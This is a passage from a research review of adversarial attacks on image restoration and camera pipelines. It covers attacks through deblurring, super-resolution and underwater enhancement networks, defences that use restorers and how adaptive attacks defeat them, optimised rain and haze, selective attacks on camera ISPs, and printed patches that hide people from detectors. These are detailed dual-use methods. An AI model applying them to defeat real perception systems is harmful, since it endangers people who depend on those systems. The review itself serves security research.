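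They also computed a single perturbation for all 100 photographs. It did slightly less damage than individual perturbations, and the one made for RCAN also degraded images from another dataset. When they attacked only the middle quarter of each image, the damage spread well beyond it, most clearly with ESRGAN and RRDB. In a physical attack, someone who controls only one part of a scene could therefore degrade the restored image of objects next to it.

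One of their measurements closely matches the sum in the first-order formula. They summed the absolute entries of the gradient of the output change at 1,024 random points within 1/255 of each image, and took the largest sum. As the formula would suggest, this maximum correlated strongly with the damage, both across networks and across images.

### Transformers that restore images

Several tests on image classifiers had suggested that transformers, which relate distant parts of an image through attention, resist attacks better than convolutional networks. *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration* (Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this holds for deblurring by attacking Restormer and two simplified versions of it, Baseline and NAFNet, on 1,111 photographs with realistic blur. After 20 steps of PGD with a budget of about 8/255, PSNR fell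 from 32.0 to 7.6 dB for Restormer, from 32.5 to 7.9 for Baseline and from 32.9 to 6.0 for NAFNet. Restormer and Baseline produced ripples around edges, and NAFNet produced grids and false colours.

Agnihotri and colleagues also tested an intermediate design between Baseline and NAFNet, in two versions with different activation functions, which transform the values passed between layers. GELU is a smooth curve, while ReLU turns all negative values into zero and has a sharp corner at zero. The table shows PSNR under a weaker attack, with a budget of about 2/255.

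| Network | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.4 | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| NAFNet | 22.5 | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| Intermediate, with GELU | 25.1 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| Intermediate, with ReLU | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.6 |

The GELU version of the intermediate design looks like the most robust of the four networks after one attack step but is by far the weakest after three, so a short attack can give a false impression of safety. The dehazers behaved differently in a test with up to 30 steps, where most of the damage came within the first ten.

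The ReLU version remained the most robust at 8/255, with 10.3 dB after 20 steps against 5.7 dB for the GELU version. Its images were blurry but had fewer artifacts, which fits the theory that a restorer can gain stability by giving up some detail. But 10.3 dB is still a severe failure, and the comparison covers only one design and one task.

Two studies also disagree about how network size affects robustness. Choi and colleagues found that larger super-resolution networks tend to be more fragile. Agnihotri and colleagues suspect that the deblurring networks Baseline and NAFNet lost robustness because they are simpler than Restormer. Their evidence is thin for networks without adversarial training, since Restormer did no better than Baseline after 20 attack steps. In both studies the networks also differ in structure, so neither isolates the effect of size.

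### Underwater enhancement

Underwater images tend to be blurred and have distorted colours. In *Unrevealed Threats*, Zhai, He and colleagues (2024) attacked five networks that correct these defects, using three datasets, perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and up to 20 steps. On EUVP-S, PSNR fell by between 4.4 dB for PhysicalNN and 20.9 dB for FUnIE-GAN (from 27.5 to 6.6 dB). Budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 had little effect, unlike in dehazing and deraining.

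Zhai and colleagues' pixel attack maximises the error in the red, green and blue values. Their colour-shift attack separates brightness from colour and maximises the error in the two colour channels only. This attack changed the hue of the output but had little effect on its content. That might mislead a detector that identifies fish or coral by colour, though one that relies on shape might cope. The experiments didn't include any detector.

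The perturbations seem to have exceeded their budget. If no value changes by more than 8 levels, the PSNR between the attacked and original input can't fall below 30.07 dB, but Zhai and colleagues report 28.3 to 29.8 dB for four of the five networks after five steps. With a budget of 1/255, all five figures are also below the minimum possible for that budget. Their published algorithm limits the size of each step but not the total change, which could explain the excess, though the equation in the text does limit the total. The excess is small after five steps but could be larger after 20.

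The figures for FUnIE-GAN need checking too. On the EUVP-I dataset, its PSNR under the pixel attack is 20.1 dB in one comparison and 7.5 dB in another that apparently uses the same images. For two of the other networks, the comparisons agree almost exactly. The study is good evidence that underwater enhancers are vulnerable, but it is not good evidence of how much loss a given attack budget causes.

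### From image quality to recognition

A large drop in PSNR shows that a restorer has magnified the perturbation, but whether the perception model fails depends on the kind of change. Under the main attack at 2/255, the six dehazers had a PSNR of 14.8 to 16.0 dB on Foggy-City. PSMB-Net scored 15.4 dB on drone images without any attack, yet it helped the detector more than any other dehazer in that test. The images differ, but the drone result shows that restoration can be useful at a PSNR of about 15 dB. A perception model can also fail when PSNR is high. The attack on PSPNet left the derained images at 28 dB but lowered mIoU to 1.9%.

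DeblurGANv2's output on attacked faces had a PSNR of 5.7 dB, which means it was further from the true face than a uniform mid-grey image, whose PSNR is always at least 6.0 dB. This score alone doesn't show that the facial detail was lost, because a photographic negative can score just as badly and still show every outline. But Gandikota and colleagues also measured the correlation between the output and the true face, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated images. It fell from 0.98 without an attack to −0.06 with one, so a face matcher would have almost no useful information.

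Targeted attacks give the clearest indication of whether a later vision model would be misled, because their results can be compared with the attacker's target image as well as the correct one. When MPRNet's output is as close to a picture of a baby as its normal restorations are to the ground truth, a recogniser that works on normal restorations should usually classify the output as a baby. The inference is weaker for a single digit on a sign, where a small remaining error could change which digit is recognised.

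Image-quality scores also can't rank restorers for use in a pipeline. For the derainers, the attack that caused the larger pixel error often did less harm to recognition, and the same mismatch could occur between ringing in Restormer's output and false colours in NAFNet's. Running one fixed detector on the attacked and unattacked outputs, which the researchers had already computed, would test this with little extra computation.

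### Diffusion and all-in-one restorers

The restorers in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier. A newer pipeline might use a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, or an all-in-one restorer, which handles several kinds of degradation with a single network. No attack paper published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the effect on a detector, segmenter or classifier placed after either kind of restorer.

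*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (2025) studies attacks on networks that can enlarge an image by any factor. For diffusion models, the closest result is Hotegni and colleagues' test of DiffBIR, but that test didn't include a perception model.

All-in-one restorers may have their own weakness. They have to respond differently to rain, haze and blur, so an attacker might try to make them apply the wrong correction. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by attacking one kind of degradation at a time and running the same detector after each attack. With a diffusion restorer, they would also have to repeat every restoration with fresh noise, because a perturbation that works with one random draw may fail with another.

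## Tests of restoration as a defence, and attacks computed through it

A restorer can also serve as a defence, since removing small unwanted changes from an image might remove an attacker's perturbation before the image reaches the perception model. Some experiments support this, but in others restorers passed perturbations on or enlarged them.

In Choi and colleagues' attack, which was computed through the super-resolution network EDSR, the network magnified the perturbations about sixteenfold. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, put EDSR in front of a classifier and found that it undid most attacks, but they mostly used perturbations computed for the classifier alone.

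### Super-resolution in front of a classifier

Mustafa and colleagues' defence first applies wavelet denoising, which splits the image into patterns of different sizes and weakens the faint ones, since these are more likely to be noise. EDSR then doubles the image's width and height, and the classifier receives the enlarged version. Mustafa and colleagues argue that natural images occupy a small region among all possible images, that an attack moves an image out of this region, and that super-resolution brings it back.

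The test used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. The attacker knew the classifier but took no account of the defence. The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 in per cent. FGSM takes a single gradient step, and I-FGSM repeats it much as PGD does. DI²-FGSM also resizes and pads the image at random during the attack, and MDI²-FGSM adds momentum, which carries part of the previous steps into each new one. The budget was 10/255 for FGSM and 16/255 for the attacks that repeat the step.

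| Attack | No defence | Wavelet denoising only | EDSR only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94.0 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| FGSM | 30.5 | 32.7 | 73.3 | 79.7 |
| I-FGSM | 11.4 | 76.4 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| CW | 0.8 | 76.3 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| DI²-FGSM | 1.4 | 18.3 | 57.2 | 67.9 |
| MDI²-FGSM | 0.6 | 5.8 | 27.1 | 31.7 |

The defence works almost perfectly against I-FGSM and CW, but MDI²-FGSM still fools the classifier on two thirds of the images. Like the other two attacks, MDI²-FGSM is computed without any knowledge of EDSR, but it is computed on resized images. This may explain why Rajabi and colleagues found that perturbations made for classifiers can survive super-resolution.

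A further test casts doubt on the explanation that EDSR makes the images natural again. On a second set of 1,000 images, I-FGSM lowered accuracy to 10.1%. EDSR alone raised it to 89.7%, and copying each pixel into a block of four raised it to 86.4%. Copying pixels adds no natural detail, so most of the recovery from this attack probably comes from the change of size, which makes the perturbation less well matched to the classifier. EDSR had a clearer advantage against FGSM, where accuracy was 69.8% with EDSR and 52.9% with pixel copying.

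Mustafa and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows both steps of the defence. On the second image set, I-FGSM then reduced accuracy to 30.7%, compared with 90.1% when the attacker ignored the defence. Even a one-step attack with a budget of 5/255 reduced accuracy to 49.5%. These results contradict their conclusion that the defence works equally well against white-box and black-box attacks.

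They base their confidence partly on another test, in which a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered accuracy by only 8.9%. This attack used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over a defence's randomness. But wavelet denoising and EDSR are deterministic, so averaging should help the attack little. A multi-step attack such as PGD should also do more damage than a one-step attack with a smaller budget. It did much less, so the attack was probably poor and its result is weak evidence about the defence.

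### A denoiser guided by the classifier

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a restorer specifically to remove adversarial perturbations. Their network estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image. They trained it on 210,000 attacked images made from 30,000 photographs, with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 16/255.

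At a budget of 16/255, a first version trained to minimise pixel error reduced the average error from 0.0437 to 0.0164 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Inception v3's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. Liao and colleagues followed the remaining error through the classifier's layers and found that it grew until, at the last layer, it was almost as large as without denoising. They call this the error amplification effect. A restorer can remove most of a perturbation and still leave the part the classifier is most sensitive to.

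The guided denoiser therefore learns from the classifier's response. With f as the denoiser and gₖ as the output of the classifier's layer k, training minimises

‖ gₖ( f(x + δ) ) − gₖ(x) ‖₁

or the sum of the absolute differences between the classifier's response to the denoised image and its response to the clean one. Liao and colleagues chose a version that compares the logits, the scores for each class before the classifier turns them into probabilities. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy in per cent.

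| Defence | No attack | Attack using Inception v3, 4/255 | Attack using Inception v3, 16/255 | Attack using Inception v4, 4/255 | Attack using Inception v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Denoiser trained on pixel error | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Denoiser guided by logits | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

With the guided denoiser, accuracy under attacks of size 4/255 was only a point lower than without an attack. The denoiser also protected a different classifier (a ResNet) and worked on classes missing from its training images. A version of it placed first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, where the organisers tested every defence against every team's attacks.

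The denoised images have a larger pixel error relative to the clean images than the attacked images did. Liao and colleagues conclude that the denoiser removes part of the adversarial perturbation and adds a helpful perturbation.

Liao and colleagues call the attacks that used Inception v3 "white-box", but the attacker had access only to the classifier. They acknowledge in a footnote that such attacks should be called oblivious, meaning that the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

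### The attack on both networks together

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, then attacked the denoiser and the classifier as one system. Standard PGD was enough because the guided denoiser is an ordinary network without random steps. With a budget of 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with the 75.2% that Liao and colleagues had reported at the same budget. It could also make the system give a randomly chosen wrong answer in 100% of cases.

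They also defeated Pixel Deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image. The replacement step has no useful gradient, so they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient. Accuracy again fell to 0%. The targeted attack succeeded in 97% of cases, even though they counted a success only if the system gave the chosen answer in at least nine of ten runs.

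Athalye and Carlini argue that security against oblivious attacks has little value, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Liao and colleagues' results still show operators what happens when an attacker overlooks the denoiser, but they can't show that the system is safe from an attacker who takes it into account.

Some restorers do not stop an oblivious attack. Jiao and colleagues computed their attack on PSPNet without taking the derainer into account, and it still succeeded. Unlike that derainer, the guided denoiser had been trained on attacked images and on the classifier's response to them.

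### An example with two pixels

Both sets of results can be right about the same restorer. Take an image with only two values and a restorer with the Jacobian

J_f = [ 1  −2 ; 0  1 ]

The first restored value rises by 1 for each unit added to the first input value and falls by 2 for each unit added to the second. The second restored value changes only with the second input value, and by the same amount. Suppose the gradient of the perception model's loss is (1, 1), with or without restoration, so the loss rises by the sum of the changes in the two values the model receives.

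An attacker who ignores the restorer raises both values and chooses δ = (ε, ε). Without a restorer, the loss rises by 2ε. With it, the first restored value changes by ε − 2ε = −ε and the second by ε, and the loss doesn't change at all. An attacker who includes the restorer uses the first-order formula:

s = J_fᵀ ∇ℓ = (1, −2 + 1) = (1, −1)

The signs of s give δ = (ε, −ε). The first restored value now changes by ε + 2ε = 3ε and the second by −ε, so the loss rises by 2ε.

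| Perturbation | Computed for | Change after restoration | Rise in loss without restorer | Rise in loss with restorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, ε) | The perception model alone | (−ε, ε) | 2ε | 0 |
| (ε, −ε) | Restorer and perception model | (3ε, −ε) | 0 | 2ε |

The worst possible rise in the loss is 2ε with or without the restorer, which changes only the perturbation that causes it. Testing only the first perturbation would therefore make the restorer look like a perfect defence, and testing only the second would show it turning a harmless change into a harmful one. A restorer gives real protection if it lowers the worst-case rise. If every entry of J_f were half as large, the adaptive attacker could raise the loss by only ε.

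In real images, restoration usually cancels only part of a perturbation made for the perception model alone. In Mustafa and colleagues' table, recovery ranges from almost complete under I-FGSM to slight under MDI²-FGSM.

### Compression and diffusion as defences

An attack can also fail for technical reasons. Attackers using BPDA often treat the restorer as if it left the image unchanged. In the example, this shortcut would lead them back to (ε, ε), and they would wrongly conclude that the defence works. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that the shortcut is fairly effective against blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image little, but much less effective against diffusion models, which alter even clean images considerably.

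JPEG compression offers little protection once an attacker computes the attack through it. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) attacked ImageNet classifiers through several compression methods, using a smooth approximation of JPEG to obtain gradients. ResNet-50's accuracy on JPEG-compressed images fell to 5.19% at 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) tested models that read a screenshot and choose where to click. JPEG compression and blur cut untargeted attack success from 73–75% to 13–21%, but the attacks were not computed through either step.

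Some learned compression methods resisted the attacks better, especially those that fill in realistic detail when they decompress an image. One method, CRDR, has adjustable realism. With perturbations of 4/255, ResNet-50's accuracy on images passed through CRDR was 16.3% with low realism and 34.5% with high realism. At 16/255, these fell to 4.1% and 8.0%, so realism helps mainly against small perturbations.

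This doesn't contradict Ohayon and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem concerns images that both look real and fit their inputs, while Räber and colleagues define realism by the output alone. They report that flawed gradients don't explain the advantage, but most of their attacks took only ten steps, and longer attacks might reduce it.

Diffusion models are the hardest of these defences to test. They add noise to the attacked image and then remove it over many steps, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through all these steps, which takes a lot of memory, so many earlier tests approximated it. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, saved memory by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing each step when they needed its gradient.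 They also averaged the classifier's output over 50 runs of the defence.

The original test of a diffusion defence on CIFAR-10's small images, with a budget of 8/255, reported 70.64% accuracy under attack. Du and colleagues used exact gradients and found 42.75%, so the original test had greatly overstated the protection. Accuracy without an attack was 93.33%. The defence still gave much more protection than the guided denoiser, though a stronger attack could lower its accuracy further. Du and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is unclear how much such a defence would help a detector or segmenter.

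Another kind of defence solves a small optimisation problem for every image. *TARO* (2026) points out that a true white-box attack on such a defence must account for how each optimisation step depends on the attacked image, and can't treat the gradients used in those steps as constants.

### Rain as the perturbation

An attacker can compute rain that misleads a vision model, instead of adding a faint pattern to an image that is already rainy. Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) did this against classifiers and detectors in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*.

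They start with a black image N in which at most 0.5% of the pixels are bright, with values between 0.7 and 1. They then make copies of N, each shifted a little further in one direction, and add them together:

R = Σᵢ kᵢ · shift(N, i·θ/n)

Here θ is the full shift, n is the number of steps and kᵢ is the weight of copy i. Each dot becomes a streak, as a falling drop does while a camera's shutter is open. The rainy image is x + R. N mainly determines the amount of rain, θ the direction and length of the streaks, and the weights their brightness and smoothness.

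The attacker changes all three to raise the loss ℓ(x + R), within limits that keep the rain realistic. The attack takes 20 gradient steps and keeps the most damaging image. A dot with the value 0.8 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.24 (61 levels) to a pixel, far more than the budgets in the earlier experiments allowed. The attack relies on people accepting the rain as ordinary weather. Thirty viewers rated the rain about as realistic as rain from a physics-based simulation.

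The table shows how often, in per cent, rain misled four classifiers. Zhai and colleagues computed the adversarial rain for Inception v3 and tested it unchanged on the others.

| Rain | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.5 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial | 98.6 | 54.3 | 50.1 | 62.5 |

Optimisation more than doubles the damage on Inception v3 but adds only 9 to 19 points on the other three classifiers, so an attacker who doesn't know the classifier gets most of the effect from the rain itself. The comparison matches the area the streaks cover but not necessarily their brightness, so some of the difference could come from brighter streaks.

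The attack also works on detectors. At a stricter overlap threshold of 0.7, it lowered the AP of one version of Faster R-CNN from 43.8 to 2.2 on COCO, and from 74.6 to 5.6 on the driving scenes of KITTI. The same rain lowered the AP of four other versions on COCO from 41–57 to 8–28. Zhai and colleagues didn't run the detectors on ordinary rain, so it is unknown how much of this loss comes from optimising the rain.

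They also tried to copy the computed rain with a watering can and an electric fan, adjusting the amount and direction of the water. The detector failed on the resulting photograph. This is a single example with no photograph of ordinary spray for comparison, so spray in any pattern might have misled the detector.

### Haze as the perturbation

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *AdvHaze*, built a similar attack from the standard model of haze:

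H = I · t + A · (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

I is the clear pixel value, H is the hazy pixel value and A is the brightness of the haze. t is the share of light from the scene that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance d and the haze density β increase. A second network estimates d from the image.

For a dark pixel with I = 0.2 and d = 10, haze with A = 0.9 and β = 0.1 gives t = 0.37 and a hazy value of 0.64. Raising β to 0.15 lowers t to 0.22 and raises the hazy value to 0.74, a change of about 26 levels on the 0–255 scale. The attacker tunes A and β in ten steps of up to 0.01 each to increase the classifier's loss.

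In one version, A and β are the same across the whole image, so the attacker controls only two numbers. On ImageNet, this misled ResNet-50 in 5.4% of cases. In the other version, both can vary smoothly across the image, and the success rate rose to 99.5%. Uniform haze therefore rarely misleads this classifier in the range tested, and the attack depends on where the haze is thicker or brighter. The perturbation computed for ResNet-50 misled three other classifiers in 43% to 46% of cases.

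Gao and colleagues did not test a detector or a dehazer. A dehazer might remove the haze and the attack with it, but smooth, uneven haze could also make it overcorrect some parts of the image and undercorrect others. An attacker who computed the attack through the dehazer would search for haze that the dehazer handles badly.

### Derainers trained on adversarial rain

Zhai and colleagues also trained a derainer on their adversarial rain, a method they call defensive deraining. For each training image, they compute several layers of adversarial rain, mix them with random weights and add the mixture to the clean or rainy image. The derainer learns to remove streaks that are especially harmful to a perception model.

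They trained two derainers, PReNet and EfDeRain, with and without this extra rain and ran Inception v3 on the output. Inception v3's accuracy was 95.9% on clean images and 54.5% on rainy ones.

| Derainer | Accuracy (%), ordinary training | Accuracy (%), with adversarial rain |
|---|---|---|
| PReNet | 82.4 | 85.6 |
| EfDeRain | 82.9 | 85.8 |

PReNet with ordinary training recovers about two thirds of the accuracy lost to rain, and training it on adversarial rain raises this to three quarters. The gain is 2.4 to 3.5 points across four classifiers and both derainers.

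Part of the benefit could come from training on more varied rain. When Zhai and colleagues mixed several layers of ordinary rain instead, PReNet's PSNR on Rain100H rose from 29.44 to 30.10 dB, compared with 30.65 dB for adversarial rain. More than half of the PSNR improvement therefore doesn't require an attack. They left the derainers trained on mixed ordinary rain out of the accuracy test, so the same comparison isn't possible for recognition.

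The rain in the accuracy test was also ordinary, so the experiment shows that adversarial rain is useful training data for bad weather, but it doesn't show that the derainers can stop the rain attack. To test that, an attacker would need to choose N, θ and the weights to maximise ℓ(f(x + R)), with the newly trained derainer as f. PReNet would be a demanding case, because it had the lowest segmentation score of the six derainers under the pixel-error attack in Yu and colleagues' benchmark.

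## Experiments with camera hardware and unknown preprocessing

In most experiments on deraining, dehazing and super-resolution, the attacker edits an image file just before restoration. A street camera first creates that file with its lens, sensor and image signal processor (ISP). In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) attacked the ISP and the lens of real cameras, using the same type of classifier on the output of each one.

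### Attacking an ISP without gradients

An ISP does some of the same work as a restorer. Phan and colleagues used two hardware ISPs. The first, which runs on Intel's Movidius Myriad 2 vision processor, removes noise from the raw values, fills in missing colours (demosaicing), adjusts brightness, removes noise again and sharpens the result. The second, the ARM Mali-C71, also reduces noise and can merge several exposures.

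To compute a perturbation of the raw values with PGD, the attacker has to pass the gradient backwards through the ISP. This isn't possible with a hardware ISP, which returns only a finished image and whose maker keeps the design secret. The attacker could instead estimate the gradient by sending many slightly different inputs, but Phan and colleagues say this would take a few thousand queries per image, at three seconds each. With 3,000 queries, one image would take two and a half hours and a thousand images more than 100 days.

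They instead trained a neural network on 4,200 raw captures to match the hardware ISP's output pixel by pixel. The network performs a simple demosaicing step and then applies a U-Net, which processes the image at several resolutions. The attacker runs PGD through this network and the classifier, then feeds the perturbed capture to the real ISP.

The first stand-in produced convincing images, but attacks computed on it often failed on the real ISP. Two functions can have nearly the same values and very different slopes. For example, a copy x + 0.01 · sin(200x) never differs from the true function x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −1 and 3, while the true slope is always 1. PGD follows slopes, so on this copy it would sometimes step in the wrong direction.

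Phan and colleagues therefore retrained the stand-in on data close to the images they wanted to attack. For each image, they used the first stand-in to compute several perturbations, ran the perturbed captures through the real ISP and added the results to the training data. This trained the second stand-in to reproduce the ISP's response to adversarial patterns. For up to 90% of images, the classifier's confidence on this stand-in's output was within 0.1 of its confidence on the real ISP's output.

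The attacker still needs the classifier's weights, a copy of the camera's image signal processor (ISP), and the target images in advance. Getting the images in advance would be hard on a street, where every frame is new.

### Fooling one camera and sparing the others

An attacker may want to cause errors on one camera model but not on others. Such an attack would be hard to investigate, because an engineer who replayed the raw capture through a different ISP would get a correct prediction.

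Let h be the attacked ISP and hᵢ each of the others. The attacker minimises

ℓₜ( h(x + δ) ) + Σᵢ λᵢ · H( g(hᵢ(x + δ)), g(hᵢ(x)) )

Here ℓₜ is small when the classifier g assigns the attacker's chosen class t. H is the cross-entropy between the class probabilities obtained through another camera with and without the perturbation, and it is smallest when the two sets match. Phan and colleagues set every λᵢ to 1 and replaced the hardware ISPs with the stand-ins.

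Phan and colleagues alternate between one PGD step on the first term and one on the sum. If the gradients of both terms point toward a higher pixel value, the value rises by two steps, and if they point in opposite directions, the steps roughly cancel. A single step on the combined objective would follow the larger gradient. They say that alternating works better, but an earlier version of their paper describes the combined step and reports exactly the same ISP results, so it is unclear which procedure produced them.

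### Results on four ISPs

Phan and colleagues showed 1,000 ImageNet images on a monitor, photographed them and added the perturbation digitally to the raw captures. They then ran the perturbed captures through the two hardware ISPs and two simple software ISPs. One software ISP only performs demosaicing, and the other also applies a bilateral filter, which smooths noise while keeping edges. The classifier was a ResNet-101 they had fine-tuned on ISP output.

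In the table, success means the attacked pipeline outputs the class the attacker chose. For the other three ISPs, any wrong answer counts as spillover. The last column counts only attacks that succeed on the attacked ISP, leave the answers for all the others unchanged and change their confidence by less than 0.15. All figures are percentages.

| Attacked ISP | Ordinary attack: success | Ordinary attack: spillover | Selective attack: success | Selective attack: spillover | Selective attack: both conditions met |
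|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5 | 28.4–39.7 | 92.2 | 0–4.3 | 87.6 |
| ARM Mali-C71 | 94.4 | 14.5–34.3 | 93.8 | 0–4.8 | 88.9 |
| Bilateral filter | 97.3 | 18.9–94.3 | 97.3 | 0–4.7 | 91.4 |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2 | 23.3–40.4 | 98.2 | 0–4.8 | 92.1 |

The selective objective barely lowers the attack's success on the targeted ISP and nearly eliminates wrong answers on the others. With the other cameras, confidence shifted by more than 0.15 on at most 7.1% of images. All the remaining spillover affects the two hardware ISPs, possibly because the attacker can calculate exact gradients for the software ISPs but has only stand-ins for the hardware.

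Perturbations computed for the ISP with the bilateral filter produced the high spillover of 94.3% when tested on the ISP without it. Spillover in the opposite direction was only 40.4%. A pattern strong enough to pass the filter will usually work without it, but the filter can remove a pattern computed for plain demosaicing. An attacker who doesn't know whether a pipeline includes smoothing might therefore do better to assume that it does.

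The attack was most successful on the demosaicing ISP, which is the closest this experiment comes to a run without a restorer. The results therefore show that an attacker can fool the classifier through a complicated ISP, but not that the extra processing makes the classifier easier to fool.

The perturbation budget was 2,000 on a raw scale of 65,536 values, equivalent to about 8/255. But an ISP usually brightens dark areas, which also amplifies the perturbations there. With a common brightness curve (a gamma of 2.2), a full-budget increase becomes about 28 levels out of 255 in a very dark area and only 5 in a moderately bright one.

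Phan and colleagues call this a physical attack because the captures and two of the ISPs were real, but the perturbation never existed in the scene. Outside the laboratory, an attacker would have to change the data between the sensor and the ISP, usually inside the camera.

### A perturbation shown on a monitor

In the lens test, Phan and colleagues displayed perturbed images on the monitor and photographed them through two lenses, a commercial Fujinon lens and a simpler three-element Cooke triplet. Both cameras used the ARM ISP. The stand-in now had to imitate the whole process from displayed image to finished photograph.

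When the selective attack targeted the Fujinon lens, it reached the chosen class on 90.7% of images and caused errors through the other lens on 4.5%. When it targeted the triplet, these rates were 91.5% and 5.2%. Without the selective objective, errors through the other lens rose to 41.4% and 34.3%, respectively. The two lenses blur fine patterns differently, and the perturbations had a distinct pattern for each lens. This suggests that the attack used details that one lens preserves and the other weakens.

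Phan and colleagues also computed perturbations of about 20/255 as if the camera would leave them unchanged, and only 0.1% produced the chosen class. When the calculation included the camera, success rose to as much as 95% under the same limit, though the perturbations became more visible. A defender who tested only attacks that ignore the camera would greatly overestimate the protection it gives, as happened with the guided denoiser.

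The camera can also enlarge a perturbation. In another test, Phan and colleagues attacked a classifier hardened against perturbations, with changes on the monitor limited to 16/255. Their success rate reached up to 58.2%, compared with the 26.6% reported by the classifier's developers. The ISP had raised the change at the classifier's input above 16/255, which shows that a limit on changes in the scene doesn't guarantee the same limit after processing. The higher success rate therefore isn't evidence that the hardening failed within its intended limit.

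The monitor setup favoured the attacker because the camera stood on a tripod facing the centre of the screen and each image had its own perturbation. A different angle, distance or light level would change how displayed pixels map to sensor pixels. The stand-in was trained on only one arrangement, so the success rates don't show how well the attack would work on a roadside sign. The test still goes further than Hu and colleagues' universal rain-removal attack, which they ran only on image files.

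### How far an ISP stands for a learned restorer

Both an ISP and a restorer can weaken, reshape or amplify a perturbation before a vision model receives it. The lens test is therefore good evidence that an attack from the scene can survive such changes. It is weaker evidence of how much damage the attack would do with a restorer, because a conventional ISP applies designed filters and can't draw on thousands of training images to invent a digit or a face. GFPGAN, a restorer, added makeup and jewellery under attack.

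A restorer with known weights is easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker can calculate its gradients directly. For a proprietary restorer, the attacker could try the same retraining method to build a stand-in. The stand-in would need to copy some very steep responses, since MPRNet appeared to amplify changes of one level to about 20. Phan and colleagues did not test a network of this kind, so their success rates may not carry over.

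When the ISP is itself a neural network, it is a restorer that reads raw data. *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) describes work that replaces the hardware ISP with a learned model, for instance to brighten dark images or raise resolution. *Neural Invisibility Cloak* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) attacks through a learned ISP that was compromised beforehand. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes that attack as poisoning the training data so that the ISP erases chosen targets from its output. Because the attack changes the ISP's weights, it needs access that Phan and colleagues' attacker doesn't have.

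### A printed patch for unknown cameras

An attacker may not know which camera will film them. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed a printed patch to hide the person carrying it from the detector YOLOv5, regardless of which camera is used.

One patch attack uses a model trained to imitate a simulated image signal processor (ISP) with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise removal. The attack alternates between improving the patch for 20 steps and changing the ISP's settings for 20 steps to make the patch less effective. This prepares the patch for difficult cameras rather than average ones.

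Wei and colleagues took 20 images of each patch with each of six cameras. The table shows the percentage of images in which the detector missed the person. AdvPatch and T-SEA are earlier methods.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
| T-SEA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| New patch, without an ISP | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
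| New patch, random ISP settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
| New patch, opposing ISP settings | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

The new patch already averages 70% without an ISP, so most of its advantage over AdvPatch comes from something other than modelling the camera. Random ISP settings don't raise this average, but settings chosen to counteract the patch increase it by about 26 points. Each camera was tested on 20 images, so a single image changes its result by five points. This makes the differences between cameras uncertain, but the overall gain is clear.

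Wei and colleagues also state that camera ISPs inherently weaken attacks, but in their experiments an extra processing step could help an attacker who hadn't planned for it. In the digital tests, four simulated ISP settings raised AdvPatch's success from 19.7% to between 22.9% and 38.3%, and the new patch also did better with every setting. Part of this increase is unrelated to the attack, since success with a patch of random noise also rose, from 7.3% to between 8.5% and 14.9%. In the photographs, JPEG compression raised the success of the patch made without an ISP from 70.0% to 90.8%.

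These patches are clearly visible, at a fifth of the person's height. The attacker does not need to know the camera but otherwise has white-box access, including the detector's weights. The test does not include a separate restorer.

### Face recognition with unknown preprocessing

Even simple steps such as cropping and resizing can weaken an attack if the attacker guesses them wrong. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. The attack was meant to protect privacy by stopping a system from matching a person's photographs. The attacker knew the recognition network, ArcFace, but not necessarily the face detector that chose the crop or the interpolation method that resized it.

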